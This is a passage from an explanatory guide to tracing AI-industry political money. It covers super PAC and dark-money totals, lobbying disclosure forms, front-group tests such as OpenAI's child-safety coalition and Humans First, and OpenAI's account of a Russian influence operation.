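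The money becomes visible when it reaches a super PAC. The figures below are in millions of dollars, run to September 30, 2026, and come from three pages of Transformer's election tracker: *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026), *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026) and *Public First* (2026). The Public First listed in the tracker is a super PAC, although it shares most of its name with the nonprofit.

| Super PAC | Total raised | From Public First Action | From the Public First super PAC |
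|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC (backs Democrats) | 20.74 | 15.40 | 4.05 |
| Defending Our Values PAC (backs Republicans) | 8.41 | 7.94 | 0.30 |
| Public First | 4.91 | 1.00 | – |

Public First Action supplied $24.3 million, more than four-fifths of what the three committees raised, excluding transfers between them. Most of the rest came from named individuals, many of them Anthropic employees, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. By December 1 the committees had spent about $26.4 million on elections, half of it to support Bores.

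Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic prohibited the use of its donations on elections. If Public First Action complied, none of the $24.3 million was Anthropic's, and donors the group has not named supplied the whole amount. The restriction does less than it seems to, though, because Anthropic's money can pay for polling and policy advertisements that other donors would otherwise have had to fund, which leaves more of their money for elections.

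The table also depends on recognising that "Public First Action" and "Public First Action Inc" in the filings are the same nonprofit. Citation Needed's *Public First* gives the network's income as $12.9 million and its spending as $23.3 million, which can't both be right. The missing income closely matches the gifts filed under "Public First Action Inc".

Transformer had criticised this structure earlier in the year, when at least $5.5 million had come from unnamed donors. It found the secrecy ironic in a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Public First Action declined to discuss its donors, as a general policy. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher who gave $500,000 to the super PAC under his own name, replied that using a nonprofit in this way "seems pretty standard".

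Cohen is right that the practice is common and lawful, but the criticism holds for the super PACs. Leading the Future's committees name all their donors, while the money from unnamed sources behind Public First Action's committees has more than quadrupled since Transformer wrote. The difference between the two networks as a whole is smaller, because most of the roughly $64 million that Leading the Future announced but did not report to the FEC has no named source either. Leading the Future's filings can also obscure who is behind a gift. Perplexity is a government contractor and may not spend on federal elections, so its $100,000 came through a legally separate company, Perplex AI. The Brockmans gave as individuals, which lets OpenAI say it is staying out of the midterms.

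Public First Action's side has also had trouble with filing deadlines. In July the FEC questioned one of its super PACs, Jobs and Democracy PAC, about late 48-hour reports. The PAC replied that it acknowledged the concern and had reviewed its filings (Jobs and Democracy PAC, 2026).

### Totals for the whole industry

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (September 29, 2026) estimates that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and dark money groups, which spend on politics without disclosing their original donors. The total combines money from Anthropic with money from Brockman, Andreessen and Horowitz. The study fairly treats them as one small group with an interest in how AI is regulated, but they often funded opposing sides. The two networks spent $21.3 million for and against Bores alone. The $180 million therefore shows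 how much the industry cares about these elections, but it is a poor measure of the size of any one campaign.

The Campaign Legal Center's total of $180 million equals Anthropic's $40 million plus the $140 million that Leading the Future announced. The center may have reached its total differently, but if it added those two figures, more than half of the total comes from announcements that no election filing confirms.

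Other totals of about this size count different things. CNBC's "more than $200 million" is the sum of what the two networks told reporters they had raised. Citation Needed's *Beneficiaries* finds that the AI industry gave $207 million to 851 federal recipients, but that total includes $42 million for Donald Trump and $23.8 million for Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC.

### Tax returns and grant databases

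The main public record for nonprofits is Form 990, the annual return they file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). A group whose financial year is the calendar year can delay filing its 2026 return until November 2027. Public First Action and Build American AI could therefore both keep their accounts for the midterm year private until a year after the election.

The return is still useful for older campaigns. It lists the five highest-paid contractors that earned more than $100,000, which can reveal a public relations agency. Schedule I lists grants of more than $5,000 to US organisations, with the amount and a stated purpose, though the purpose is often just "general support". The public copy of Schedule B leaves out donors' names, and since 2020 the IRS has not collected them for 501(c)(4)s and trade associations.

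An investigator can sometimes identify a group's donors by searching for its name in other organisations' Schedule I filings. ProPublica's free database of tax returns makes this practical. The search can find gifts from charities and trade associations, but not direct donations from individuals or companies, which don't file a Form 990.

Private foundations disclose more, because their tax return, Form 990-PF, lists every grant paid during the year and any approved for future payment. Wealthy donors can avoid this disclosure by giving through a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity from which the donor recommends grants. Public filings then list the charity as the giver and omit the donor's name, even though everyone has filed correctly.

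Some funders, including Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, also publish their own lists of grants, often before the tax return appears and with some explanation of each grant. These lists are voluntary, so it makes sense to check them against tax returns. A mismatch may have an innocent explanation. For example, a database may show the full amount of a three-year grant at once, while the tax return shows each year's payment.

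Grant records make AI safety groups much easier to investigate than their opponents. Foundations fund a large share of AI safety work and have to list their grants. A company or investment firm can pay for advocacy out of its ordinary budget, and it doesn't have to itemise that spending publicly unless the money goes to elections or registered lobbying. If an investigator finds forty grants on one side and three on the other, the difference is partly due to these disclosure rules.

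### Foreign-agent registrations

People sometimes allege that a foreign government is behind a campaign. The Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government, party, company or individual to register with the Justice Department. Registrants file their contracts and report what they were paid and which officials and journalists they contacted. These filings can be the most detailed records, because they cover instructions as well as money.

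Many people who work for foreign clients don't have to register under the US Foreign Agents Registration Act. Lobbyists for a foreign company can usually register under the ordinary lobbying law instead, if no foreign government is the main beneficiary. A missing registration is also weak evidence of innocence, since anyone running a secret campaign would be unlikely to file one. The risk of prosecution is fairly low, because in February 2025 the US attorney general limited criminal charges under the act to conduct resembling traditional espionage.

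### The OpenAI subpoenas

A party to a lawsuit can demand records that are not in public filings. OpenAI did this in 2025 while defending a suit by co-founder Elon Musk over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. In October, NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it. They included the Future of Life Institute, The Midas Project and Encode, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

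OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that several groups had opposed the restructuring soon after Musk sued, and that Encode had filed a brief supporting part of his case. OpenAI wanted to know who funded them and whether they were working with Musk. Those are reasonable questions, and AI safety groups ask the same ones about Build American AI.

The recipients said the demands went beyond funding. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said OpenAI asked for the group's communications about SB 53, a California AI safety law that Encode had supported. Tyler Johnston said OpenAI asked The Midas Project for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former OpenAI employee the group had spoken to about the restructuring. Such a list would show whether the critics were coordinating, but it would also expose people who had spoken in confidence.

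When the dispute became public in October 2025, no evidence had emerged that Musk funded or directed either group. Both groups denied taking money from him, and Calvin said that Encode refused to hand over documents and that OpenAI did not pursue the matter. Even if a subpoena had succeeded, the public might not have learned much, since courts often keep such documents confidential.

Critics called the subpoenas an attempt to intimidate small organisations that could not afford the legal bills. Johnston said insurers then refused to cover The Midas Project. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, said publicly that the tactic did not look good. OpenAI's motive is hard to establish from outside, but a demand this broad can deter critics whatever the motive.

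US courts have long recognised that danger. In 1958 the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain the membership lists of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, because exposure would deter people from joining. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state their major donors' names. A federal appeals court applied similar protection in a private lawsuit in 2010, shielding a campaign's internal messages from its opponents. Under that reasoning, OpenAI could defend a request for records of payments from Musk far more easily than a request for everything a group had written about a bill.

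## Reading lobbying records

Lobbying reports cover paid contact with officials about particular laws, which election and tax records mostly leave out. They are due within three weeks of the end of each quarter, so they are fairly current. They show who hired whom, roughly for how much and on what subjects, but not what the lobbyists asked for. People who quote totals from these reports often misread what the totals cover.

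### The federal filings

*2025 Lobbying Disclosure* (2026), a yearly audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the filings that the Lobbying Disclosure Act requires. Lobbying firms have a $3,500 threshold for registering a client, while an organisation with its own lobbyists registers if it expects to spend more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying. Both then file quarterly reports that list the amount of money, the subjects, the parts of government their lobbyists contacted and the lobbyists' names. Individual lobbyists and the organisations that employ them also file twice-yearly reports on political contributions.

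Registrations can be very brief. Kountoupes Denham Carr & Reid's *Lobbying Registration* for Anthropic, which took effect in December 2025, names four lobbyists and describes their work in one line as issues relating to the "safety, development and use of artificial intelligence".

A registration must also name any other organisation that contributes more than $5,000 a quarter to the lobbying and helps to plan or control it. This rule could expose the sponsor of a front group, but a sponsor that only provides money need not be named.

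### One report, line by line

Anthropic (2026) filed its report for the first quarter of 2026 on April 20.

| Line on the form | Anthropic's entry | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1–7: registrant and client | Anthropic, as both | The report covers its own lobbyists. Outside firms file separately |
| 8–11: period and type | First quarter, original report | An amended report replaces the original, so adding the two counts the money twice |
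| 12–13: income or expenses | $1,560,000 in expenses | Firms report income and organisations report expenses, to the nearest $10,000. Expenses include fees to outside firms |
| 14: accounting method | A | Covers federal lobbying only. Methods B and C use tax definitions, which also take in state and grassroots lobbying |
| 15: issue codes | Computer industry, science and technology, defence | The official list has no code for AI |
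| 16: specific issues | Sixteen subjects, bills and rules, most of them repeated under every code | Free text, and the only place where bills appear |
| 17: bodies contacted | House, Senate, White House Office | No officials' names, dates or number of meetings |
| 18: lobbyists | Seven people, three of them new | Includes past government jobs. One lobbyist had worked for a member of Congress until that January |
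| 19: foreign interests | None | Would name foreign owners or affiliates with a stake in the issue |

The $1.56 million is a single figure for the quarter. Nothing in the report divides it between subjects, bills or lobbyists.

Line 16 is usually the most informative. One of Anthropic's entries lists the AI OVERWATCH Act with the note "matters related to export controls and model distillation" (distillation means training one model on another's outputs). The entry doesn't show whether Anthropic supported the bill, opposed it or wanted to change a clause.

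Filers must by law list bill numbers as far as practicable, but some give much less detail than others. OpenAI's report for the last quarter of 2025, filed on the U.S. Senate's *LD-2 Disclosure Form* (2026), lists only "Artificial intelligence, cloud computing and infrastructure, cybersecurity, copyright" under the computer industry code.

Comparing reports over time can also mislead. Anthropic's next *Lobbying Report* (2026) uses seven issue codes instead of three, adding health, consumer safety, energy and labour. Anthropic had already listed all four subjects in the first quarter under its computer industry code, so the added codes do not necessarily mean that its lobbying expanded.

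Some filers reuse old text. In July 2026 Allegiance Strategies (2026), a lobbying firm, reported $30,000 in quarterly income from the American Security Fund, a nonprofit concerned with AI safety and biosecurity. The report's list of bills begins with several from 2023, which expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The same person signed a report in April, available in the U.S. Senate (2026) database, that starts with the same list. The newer bills at the end probably better reflect what the firm was working on.

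Shared bill numbers are weak evidence of coordination. A *Lobbying Report* (2026), apparently from the AI Policy Network, an AI safety group, lists at least four of the bills in Anthropic's second-quarter report. Three of them concern export controls on chips or chipmaking equipment, and a chip company fighting those controls would list the same three.

### "One in four lobbyists"

The widely repeated claim that a quarter of federal lobbyists work on AI comes from *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O'Grady, 2026), a study written for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants AI regulated. Tanglis and O'Grady searched the House's lobbying data for mentions of AI, data centres, autonomous vehicles and a few related terms such as facial recognition, and found 3,570 lobbyists who had reported such work at least once in 2025. They divided this by 13,699, the number of federal lobbyists according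 to OpenSecrets, a research group that tracks money in politics, to get 26 percent.

The arithmetic is right, but a lobbyist who raised AI once counts as much as one who works on nothing else. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce has the most AI lobbyists, 91, largely because its big staff lobbies on almost everything that affects business. Tanglis and O'Grady acknowledge that the lobbyists they counted work on many issues, and for most of them AI may be a small part of the job.

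Keyword searches also pick up reports that have little to do with AI policy. One *Lobbying Report* (2026) lists its issue as engagement with a new custom AI platform, which sounds more like a sales pitch than policy advocacy.

The same searches miss relevant work. In one report, the Alliance for Secure AI Action (2026), an advocacy group, gave its subject as "artifical intelligence", a misspelling that an exact search for the phrase would skip. A report might also give only a bill's number or a vague subject. Tanglis and O'Grady warn that some companies that wrote "energy infrastructure" were probably lobbying on data centres, and they expect their method to undercount for this reason. Missed reports do lower the count, but casual mentions of AI raise it, and nobody has measured which error is larger.

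The share more than doubled in three years, from 11 percent in 2022. Argyll objects in a brief online post, *Fergus Argyll's Shortform*, that everyone just started writing "AI" everywhere in 2023. Some of the growth is probably relabelling, but relabelling can't explain all of it, since OpenAI and Anthropic barely lobbied before 2023. To find out how much it explains, an investigator could check whether clients that began mentioning AI also hired more lobbyists or spent more money.

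### "$105 million"

A post on the blog The Counterfactual, republished on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that the AI industry spent $105 million on federal lobbying in 2025, then gives the one-in-four figure. Both numbers also appear in *AI Boom on K Street* (Moore, 2026), which is probably their source. There, however, the $105 million is the total that eleven large technology companies spent on federal lobbying on any subject.

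The primary sources are the companies' own quarterly reports. According to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, Amazon $17.89 million, Alphabet $13.10 million, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million. Those five account for about two-thirds of the total. Much of this money had nothing to do with AI, since Meta also lobbies on child safety and privacy, and Amazon on taxes and government contracts.

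The Counterfactual compares the $105 million that eleven companies spent on lobbying with the $310,000 that the CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, spent in the same year. The first figure covers the companies' lobbying on every subject, while the second covers only one group's lobbying on AI. The industry does spend far more than AI safety groups, but the 340-to-1 ratio between these figures overstates the gap in spending on AI policy.

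Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbyists received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Since each lobbying report gives only one amount, anyone making such an estimate must either count the whole fee whenever a report mentions AI or assume what share of it was for AI work.

The results depend heavily on that choice. Bloomberg Government called $37.2 million in the last quarter of 2025 a record. *K-Street AI Spending Boom Fueled by Startups and Big Tech* (Oprysko, 2026) reports a Bloomberg Government figure of more than $53 million for the first quarter of 2026, up 36 percent on a year earlier. That would put the first quarter of 2025 at about $39 million, which is higher than the record. The two figures must be based on different methods, so the apparent jump from $37 million to $53 million in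 one quarter isn't reliable.

### Spending in 2026

The fairest way to compare organisations is by their total spending on federal lobbying in the same quarter, counting fees to outside firms once. The second quarter of 2026 is the latest with separate figures available for all four companies. The company figures below come from Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* and Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

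| Organisation | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Meta | $5.99 million |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million |
| Nvidia | $1.25 million |
| OpenAI | $1.2 million |
| Open Philanthropy Action Fund | $110,000 or $220,000 |
| American Security Fund | $30,000, through one outside firm |

Legis1, a site that summarises lobbying filings, lists two reports of $110,000 each for the Open Philanthropy Action Fund but does not give their subject. The fund is linked to Coefficient Giving, which also funds causes other than AI safety, so the lobbying may not have been about AI. If one report repeats the other, the total is $110,000 rather than $220,000.

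The table leaves out some of the larger AI safety groups, so it understates what these groups spend. According to Legis1, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours AI safeguards, spent $2.81 million. Legis1 doesn't give the period, but even if the figure covers several years, it is far more than the CAIS Action Fund spent. Legis1 also reports that the AI Policy Network spent $349,000 in the first nine months of 2025.

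Anthropic spent about $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than the $3.1 million it spent in all of 2025.

Totals in the press often disagree, perhaps because some people add outside firms' fees to a company figure that already includes them. OpenAI reported $1.02 million for the first quarter of 2026, according to *Sam Altman*, a profile by the watchdog group Revolving Door Project. OpenAI paid four outside firms $330,000 that quarter, so adding their fees again would make the total about a third too high. The same mistake may explain why the Washington Examiner's *AI giant's lobbyist spending exploded as it clashed with Trump administration* gives Anthropic $1.1 million for the last quarter of 2025, when the company reported $840,000.

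*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) puts Meta's lobbying spending at $5.9 million for the third quarter of 2026. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), another watchdog, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million that quarter, 22 percent more than in the second. That implies a second-quarter total of about $6.1 million, but the three figures in the table add up to $4.4 million. POGO seems to count more broadly, so its $7.5 million can't be used to extend the table without adjustment.

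### The European Union and the US states

Organisations on the EU's Transparency Register estimate their lobbying costs once a year, in bands such as €100,000 to €199,999. A group in that band could nearly double its spending without its reported band changing. The estimate covers more than most US figures do, including publicity campaigns, position papers and opinion polls aimed at EU policy. Nonprofits that don't represent commercial interests must also name any donor that supplied more than €10,000 and more than a tenth of their budget. US nonprofits can usually keep such donors' names private.

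No EU law requires lobbyists to register, but the European Parliament, the Council and the European Commission make registration a condition of some kinds of access. Commissioners, their advisers and the heads of Commission departments meet only registered lobbyists, and they publish the date and subject of each meeting. An organisation that only emails junior officials can stay off the register. The published meetings are still an advantage over the US system, where a report lists "Senate" without naming any senators.

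US states have their own lobbying disclosure rules. Colorado, which passed a broad AI law in 2024, requires lobbyists to disclose whether a client supports a bill, opposes it, wants to amend it or is only monitoring it. Federal reports lack this information. However, a client that does not want to commit itself can choose "monitoring".

State records can also suggest coordination where there may be none. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that Encode and the Secure AI Project, which both support AI safety laws, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other in early January. Many groups hire lobbyists at that time because Nebraska's legislature is opening its session, so the timing is very weak evidence of coordination.

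### What stays out of the records

Federal totals don't show whether the money was spent for or against regulation. POGO's total includes Anthropic, which asks for regulation and spent more in the second quarter than either OpenAI or Nvidia. POGO nevertheless quotes Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, as saying that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". To find out what a lobbyist wanted, an investigator has to look for public statements, letters to legislators or draft amendments.

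Lobbying records often omit strategic advice and public relations. Suppose Halden, a maker of hiring software, wants to stop a federal audit bill. It pays a former senator to plan the campaign, but the senator never contacts an official and so doesn't have to register as a lobbyist. Halden also spends $2 million on advertisements urging voters to call Congress. If Halden reports its lobbying expenses under Method A, it leaves out the advertisements. A small trade group that spends $15,000 a quarter on its own lobbyist to oppose the bill files no report.

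Some influence also takes place in bodies that lobbying law doesn't cover, so it doesn't appear in lobbying reports. Tanglis and O'Grady give the example of a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission whose consulting firm represents data centre companies in rule-making discussions at PJM, the operator of a large regional electricity market. That work can affect how data centres get their power.

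GAO's audit offers only limited reassurance about these gaps. GAO checked 101 quarterly reports and estimated that lobbyists could document the amount of money in 94 percent of cases, and that about 22 percent of reports may have failed to properly disclose lobbyists' past government jobs. But the law doesn't require GAO to look for people who should have registered and didn't, or to check whether a report covers all the lobbying that took place.

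## Finding out who stands behind an advocacy group

A lobbying report can show that a group hired a lobbyist without showing who is behind the group. To call the group a front, an investigator has to show that a sponsor created or controls it and that its audience wasn't told. Many exposés establish only the first of these. Some establish neither and show only that the group shares an office with its alleged sponsor.

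### What to check

Most of these checks use free public records. The weak signs are common among groups that have nothing to do with each other.

| Check | Where to look | Weak sign | Strong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding | State company registers, campaign filings | Same law firm or registered agent as another group | A sponsor's employees signed the papers |
| Address | The same records | Shared building or mail centre | The sponsor's own office |
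| Website | Domain records, archived copies | Recent registration | The sponsor's name disappears from a page |
| Staff and vendors | Tax returns, career histories | Former colleagues, same consultancy | People on the sponsor's payroll run the group |
| Job advertisements | Careers pages, archived copies | Managers set the strategy | The sponsor is hiring someone to run the "independent" group |
| First funding | Tax returns, grant lists, the group itself | A grant to a group that already existed | One sponsor has supplied all the money from the start |
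| Members | Bylaws, phone calls | A short list | Members don't know who runs the group, or can't change its position |

A registered agent is the person or company that accepts legal papers on a group's behalf. One commercial agent may serve thousands of organisations, so sharing an agent is almost no evidence that two groups are connected. A single document can contain both weak and strong evidence of who backs a group. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California campaign filing, lists an office suite in Sacramento and a law firm's email address for the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. Any other committee that uses the same lawyers could have the same details. But the filing also gives the committee's registered name, which includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI".

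Archived copies of a website are useful because a group can rewrite its pages after a reporter calls. Occasionally a site's operators expose much more. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* reports that the news site Acutus left its internal records in view.

Job advertisements can be revealing because organisations write them for applicants rather than for the public. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Job Opening* lists, as a possible project, working with the team behind #TeamTrees, a tree-planting fundraiser led by YouTubers, on a campaign about artificial general intelligence. Team Human's *#TeamHuman* is a petition for a global slowdown of AI, "led by your favorite creators". It states beneath the sign-up form that the Center for AI Safety will deliver the signatures to lawmakers. If this is the campaign the advertisement refers to, the center may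 have done more than deliver signatures. Still, the petition is unlikely to be a front, because it names the center where people sign.

*Communications Director*, a draft job advertisement from Humans in Control, another grassroots group, gives the executive director "final authority on strategy" and makes a colleague responsible for managing grassroots organising. That would undercut any claim that volunteers run the group, but it isn't evidence of a hidden sponsor, because most nonprofits work this way.

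The last check is to phone the members. Suppose the shop owners in the Main Street Hiring Alliance, which the hypothetical software company Halden set up through its agency, changed their minds and voted to support the audit bill. Halden controls the Alliance if the agency would replace them with other shop owners, but not if the Alliance would then support the bill.

### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

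OpenAI openly supported the policy that this coalition promoted. On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy nonprofit, jointly announced the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act, a proposed California ballot measure that merged their rival proposals (Common Sense Media, 2026). The complaint is that groups asked to join the coalition weren't told who was behind it.

Most of the evidence on OpenAI's role in a child-safety coalition comes from an investigation the San Francisco Standard published in April. The fullest summary is Zukas (2026), *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition Around Rules It Stands to Profit*, on a VPN company's blog. Three OpenAI lawyers formed the coalition's political committee on January 8, and OpenAI supplied all of the committee's money. In February, emails asking child-safety groups for support described the initiative as "sponsored by Common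 Sense". OpenAI's name appeared only in legally required fine print on an attached flyer, and by March it was gone from there too. The coalition's homepage and membership page didn't mention OpenAI. Two of the fourteen listed members resigned when they found out about the connection, and a third member first heard of it from the Standard's reporter. The emails also named state legislators' offices as collaborators, but the legislators told the Standard they had not discussed any bill with the coalition.

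The state filing supports part of this account. Ann O'Leary signed it for OpenAI on January 22, nearly two months before the coalition launched publicly on March 17, so anyone who searched the state's records could have found the sponsor. But a small nonprofit that receives an email about protecting children has little reason to search campaign filings. The filing shows that OpenAI told the state about its role, but not that anyone told the groups whose endorsement the coalition wanted.

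Some of the coverage is careless. The headline of Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* is about OpenAI funding the nonprofits' own work, but the article describes an OpenAI-funded coalition that asked nonprofits for endorsements. The article also reports that Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, declined to join after discovering OpenAI's involvement. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI Turns Out to Be Sneakily* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI pledged $10 million to promote the Act, but it isn't clear how much of that went to the coalition.

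OpenAI did not reply to Gizmodo, but it had openly announced its support for the measure, and the coalition's public affairs firms handled at least some of the outreach. No public document shows who decided to leave OpenAI's name out, so deliberate concealment by the company remains an inference. That inference seems fair for the website, because OpenAI was the only funder and could presumably have had the site corrected quickly. The omission may also have misled journalists. The Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence* notes that NBC Bay Area reported OpenAI was "joining forces with" the coalition, as though the two were separate.

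On this evidence, the coalition was a front group when it launched, at least in its dealings with the organisations it approached. Its members could resign, but it is still unclear whether they had any say over its policies.

### Humans First

The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* makes a similar charge against the other side, alleging that staff at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit, built a "fake grassroots movement" called Humans First to win over conservatives without disclosing their role.

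The Dossier is right about who founded the group. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, CAIS managing director Oliver Zhang and a colleague, Arunim Agarwal, incorporated what became Humans First in California in January 2026. CAIS also lent the group startup money. Its chair, the conservative activist Amy Kremer, told Transformer that the group had not yet repaid the loan and declined to give the amount.

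The evidence of concealment is more mixed. At a town hall in New York in March, the month of the public launch, a reporter from Spitfire News asked where the money came from, and an organiser answered that CAIS had incubated the group. That answer counts against a secret operation, but most of the fifty or so people in the room probably never asked. The Dossier criticises the website for omitting the founders, and an archived copy from March could show whether the site named CAIS at the time. If it did not, an investigator who considers OpenAI's fine print inadequate should also consider an answer given only to a reporter inadequate.

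The word "fake" is harder to defend. Joe Allen, who helped found the group, was a technology writer and then an editor on Steve Bannon's War Room programme. He was already summarising his views on AI as "Humans First" in May 2025, and by his account, talks with CAIS about creating the group started that summer. The Dossier also says the Future of Life Institute played a part in his becoming a co-founder, but its evidence is that one of the institute's leaders invited him to two gatherings.

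Transformer's reporter also attended a protest against a data centre in New Jersey, where more than thirty people of varied politics turned out in smoke and heavy rain. Most of those interviewed knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The protesters were plainly real citizens with their own grievance, but Humans First had mostly lent its name to a local campaign, so the turnout doesn't show that the group has many members.

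The Dossier cites no document to support its claim that the group is a "censorship vehicle." It argues that AI safety rules would let hostile institutions decide what AI systems may say. Humans First's known demands include a Florida bill requiring a parent's permission for children to use companion chatbots, and a pledge by politicians to refuse money from eleven AI companies, including Anthropic. In May, the group released a letter asking President Trump to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. People can object to these proposals on free-speech grounds, but an objection to what the policies would do doesn't establish why anyone founded the group.

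Kremer denied the funding charge in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026). She said Humans First had taken no money from Dustin Moskovitz, the billionaire behind Coefficient Giving, and that he had not donated to CAIS for several years. An investigator could check the second statement against Coefficient Giving's published grants. Even if both statements are true, there could still be an indirect link, because Coefficient Giving had given CAIS more than $10 million and CAIS then made the loan.

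It is also unclear who controls Humans First now. In April it became an openly conservative organisation with Kremer as chair, and it has since hired several veterans of Trump's campaigns. There is no public evidence that CAIS gives her instructions, though it may have influence as a lender. CAIS did not respond to Transformer, and Humans First did not answer Transformer's question about other funders. CAIS's 2026 tax return should help, because charities must list related organisations, including any nonprofit they control. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so Transformer's report of the unpaid loan is more persuasive than its warm description of the protest, because the report embarrasses its funder's side.

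So Humans First began as a CAIS project and may since have become independent. Any verdict on it needs a date.

### Targeted Victory

The case against Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, consists mostly of people's careers. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* lists these connections:

- Zac Moffatt, who co-founded the firm, is one of two people running Leading the Future.
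- Nathan Leamer, a former vice president, runs Build American AI, most of whose donors are unnamed.
- Jill Barclay, a former managing director, is Build American AI's legal president, according to company filings.
- Josh Arnold, another former executive, is a registered lobbyist on AI for Andreessen Horowitz.

Moffatt is the strongest link to Targeted Victory because he had recently taken a senior post at its parent company, Stagwell. The other three had left the firm. People in politics often hire former colleagues, and a big consultancy has many former employees, so overlap like this is likely even if the firm has no role in the campaign. Such a role is somewhat more plausible given the firm's history, since the Washington Post reported in 2022 that Meta had hired it to turn the public against TikTok.

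None of this shows that Targeted Victory itself directs the campaign. A contract or a record of payments might show that, but the super PACs' election filings mostly list only the two Delaware companies as payees. Transformer's subtitle, which refers to a network of the firm's alumni, fits the evidence better than its headline, which puts the consultancy "at the heart" of the fight.

Transformer could not reach Barclay, but Leamer answered a question about the Digital First Project, which he also runs. He described it as "a project within" a nonprofit called American Resolve, whose president was also a Targeted Victory executive, according to its tax filings. A search of company registers can miss a project like this because it may have no incorporation papers or tax return of its own, so the investigator has to find the parent organisation first.

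Leading the Future is not a front group. Its super PACs name their donors, and its leaders told the Wall Street Journal that they meant to be a "counterforce" to people trying to slow AI down. Build American AI is openly affiliated with it. The network hides a good deal about its money, but it is open about which side it is on and who leads it. By the same reasoning, AI safety groups are not front groups just because their staff all seem to have worked for one another.

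### Openly funded allies

OpenAI has also campaigned openly on child safety. In August 2026, it wrote to California's governor under its own name to support SB 1119, a bill on companion chatbots (OpenAI, 2026). In November, OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* announced $2 million for a research network. If the network later publishes findings that suit the company, readers can take the funding into account. Calling the network a front would require evidence of hidden control, such as a private right to veto its papers.

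Common Sense Media is also better described as an ally. It filed a ballot measure that competed with OpenAI's before the two joined forces, and it announced the partnership itself. A group that has publicly opposed its partner, and could do so again, is unlikely to be controlled by it. Opponents of the joint measure coordinated too. EPIC (2026), a privacy organisation, joined a coalition of advocacy groups in a letter urging OpenAI to withdraw the measure, but the signatories put their names to the letter, so OpenAI knew who was behind it.

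### The International Burke Institute and what platforms can see

Sometimes the supposed organisation is largely invented. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 25, 2026) describes the International Burke Institute, which called itself an "expert community" and had a street address in Israel. The institute published an index of countries' sovereignty that flattered Russia. The investigation shows how much more a platform can see than an outsider, although the institute was not campaigning about AI policy.

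Anyone could have made some of the checks. The institute's web domain dated only from February 2025. OpenAI's investigators examined 36 articles that the site linked to its experts and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong names. One supposed migration specialist was an Australian professor of food chemistry. An article on Germany referred to the "Svetofor coalition", using a word for "traffic light" found in Russian and several other Slavic languages. An English or German writer would have used the word from their own language.

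Other evidence was visible only to OpenAI. The people promoting the institute wrote their ChatGPT prompts in Russian, asked for English posts without linguistic clues to their origin, and used VPNs to get around OpenAI's ban on users in Russia. One of them made logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at several countries, and repeatedly asked for summaries of the channels' activity in Russian. An outsider might have noticed some of the channels sharing the institute's posts, but could not have seen that one user worked on all of them. Platforms may also hold login addresses, payment details and deleted drafts.

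The public evidence shows that the institute was not what it claimed to be. The link to Russia depends mainly on account records that OpenAI has not released, so outsiders must largely trust the company on that point. OpenAI also chooses which investigations to publish and has its own interests in policy debates. Its claims here are fairly cautious. It concludes that the accounts "very likely originated in Russia" but does not say that the Russian government ran them, and it judges that the immediate impact was limited. The Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each, while typical social media posts drew few views.

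OpenAI had the prompts, but its models had not produced the website's articles, so it had to investigate those from the outside like anyone else. It also found signs that a handful of real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI could not determine how these people were connected to the operators in Russia, and they may not have known about the operators.

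## Mapping funders and think tanks, and adding up their money

Many accusations in AI policy concern a whole network of groups. The accuser draws a diagram of funders, think tanks and officials, then adds up the money, and the total can run to billions of dollars. The overall impression can be wrong even if every line in the diagram is accurate, because it depends heavily on which links and sums the accuser chose to include.

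### Nodes, links and measures

A network map consists of nodes, usually organisations or people, and the links between them. The investigator decides what counts as a link. Four kinds are common in maps of policy debates:

- A grant records that money went from one organisation to another on a certain date.
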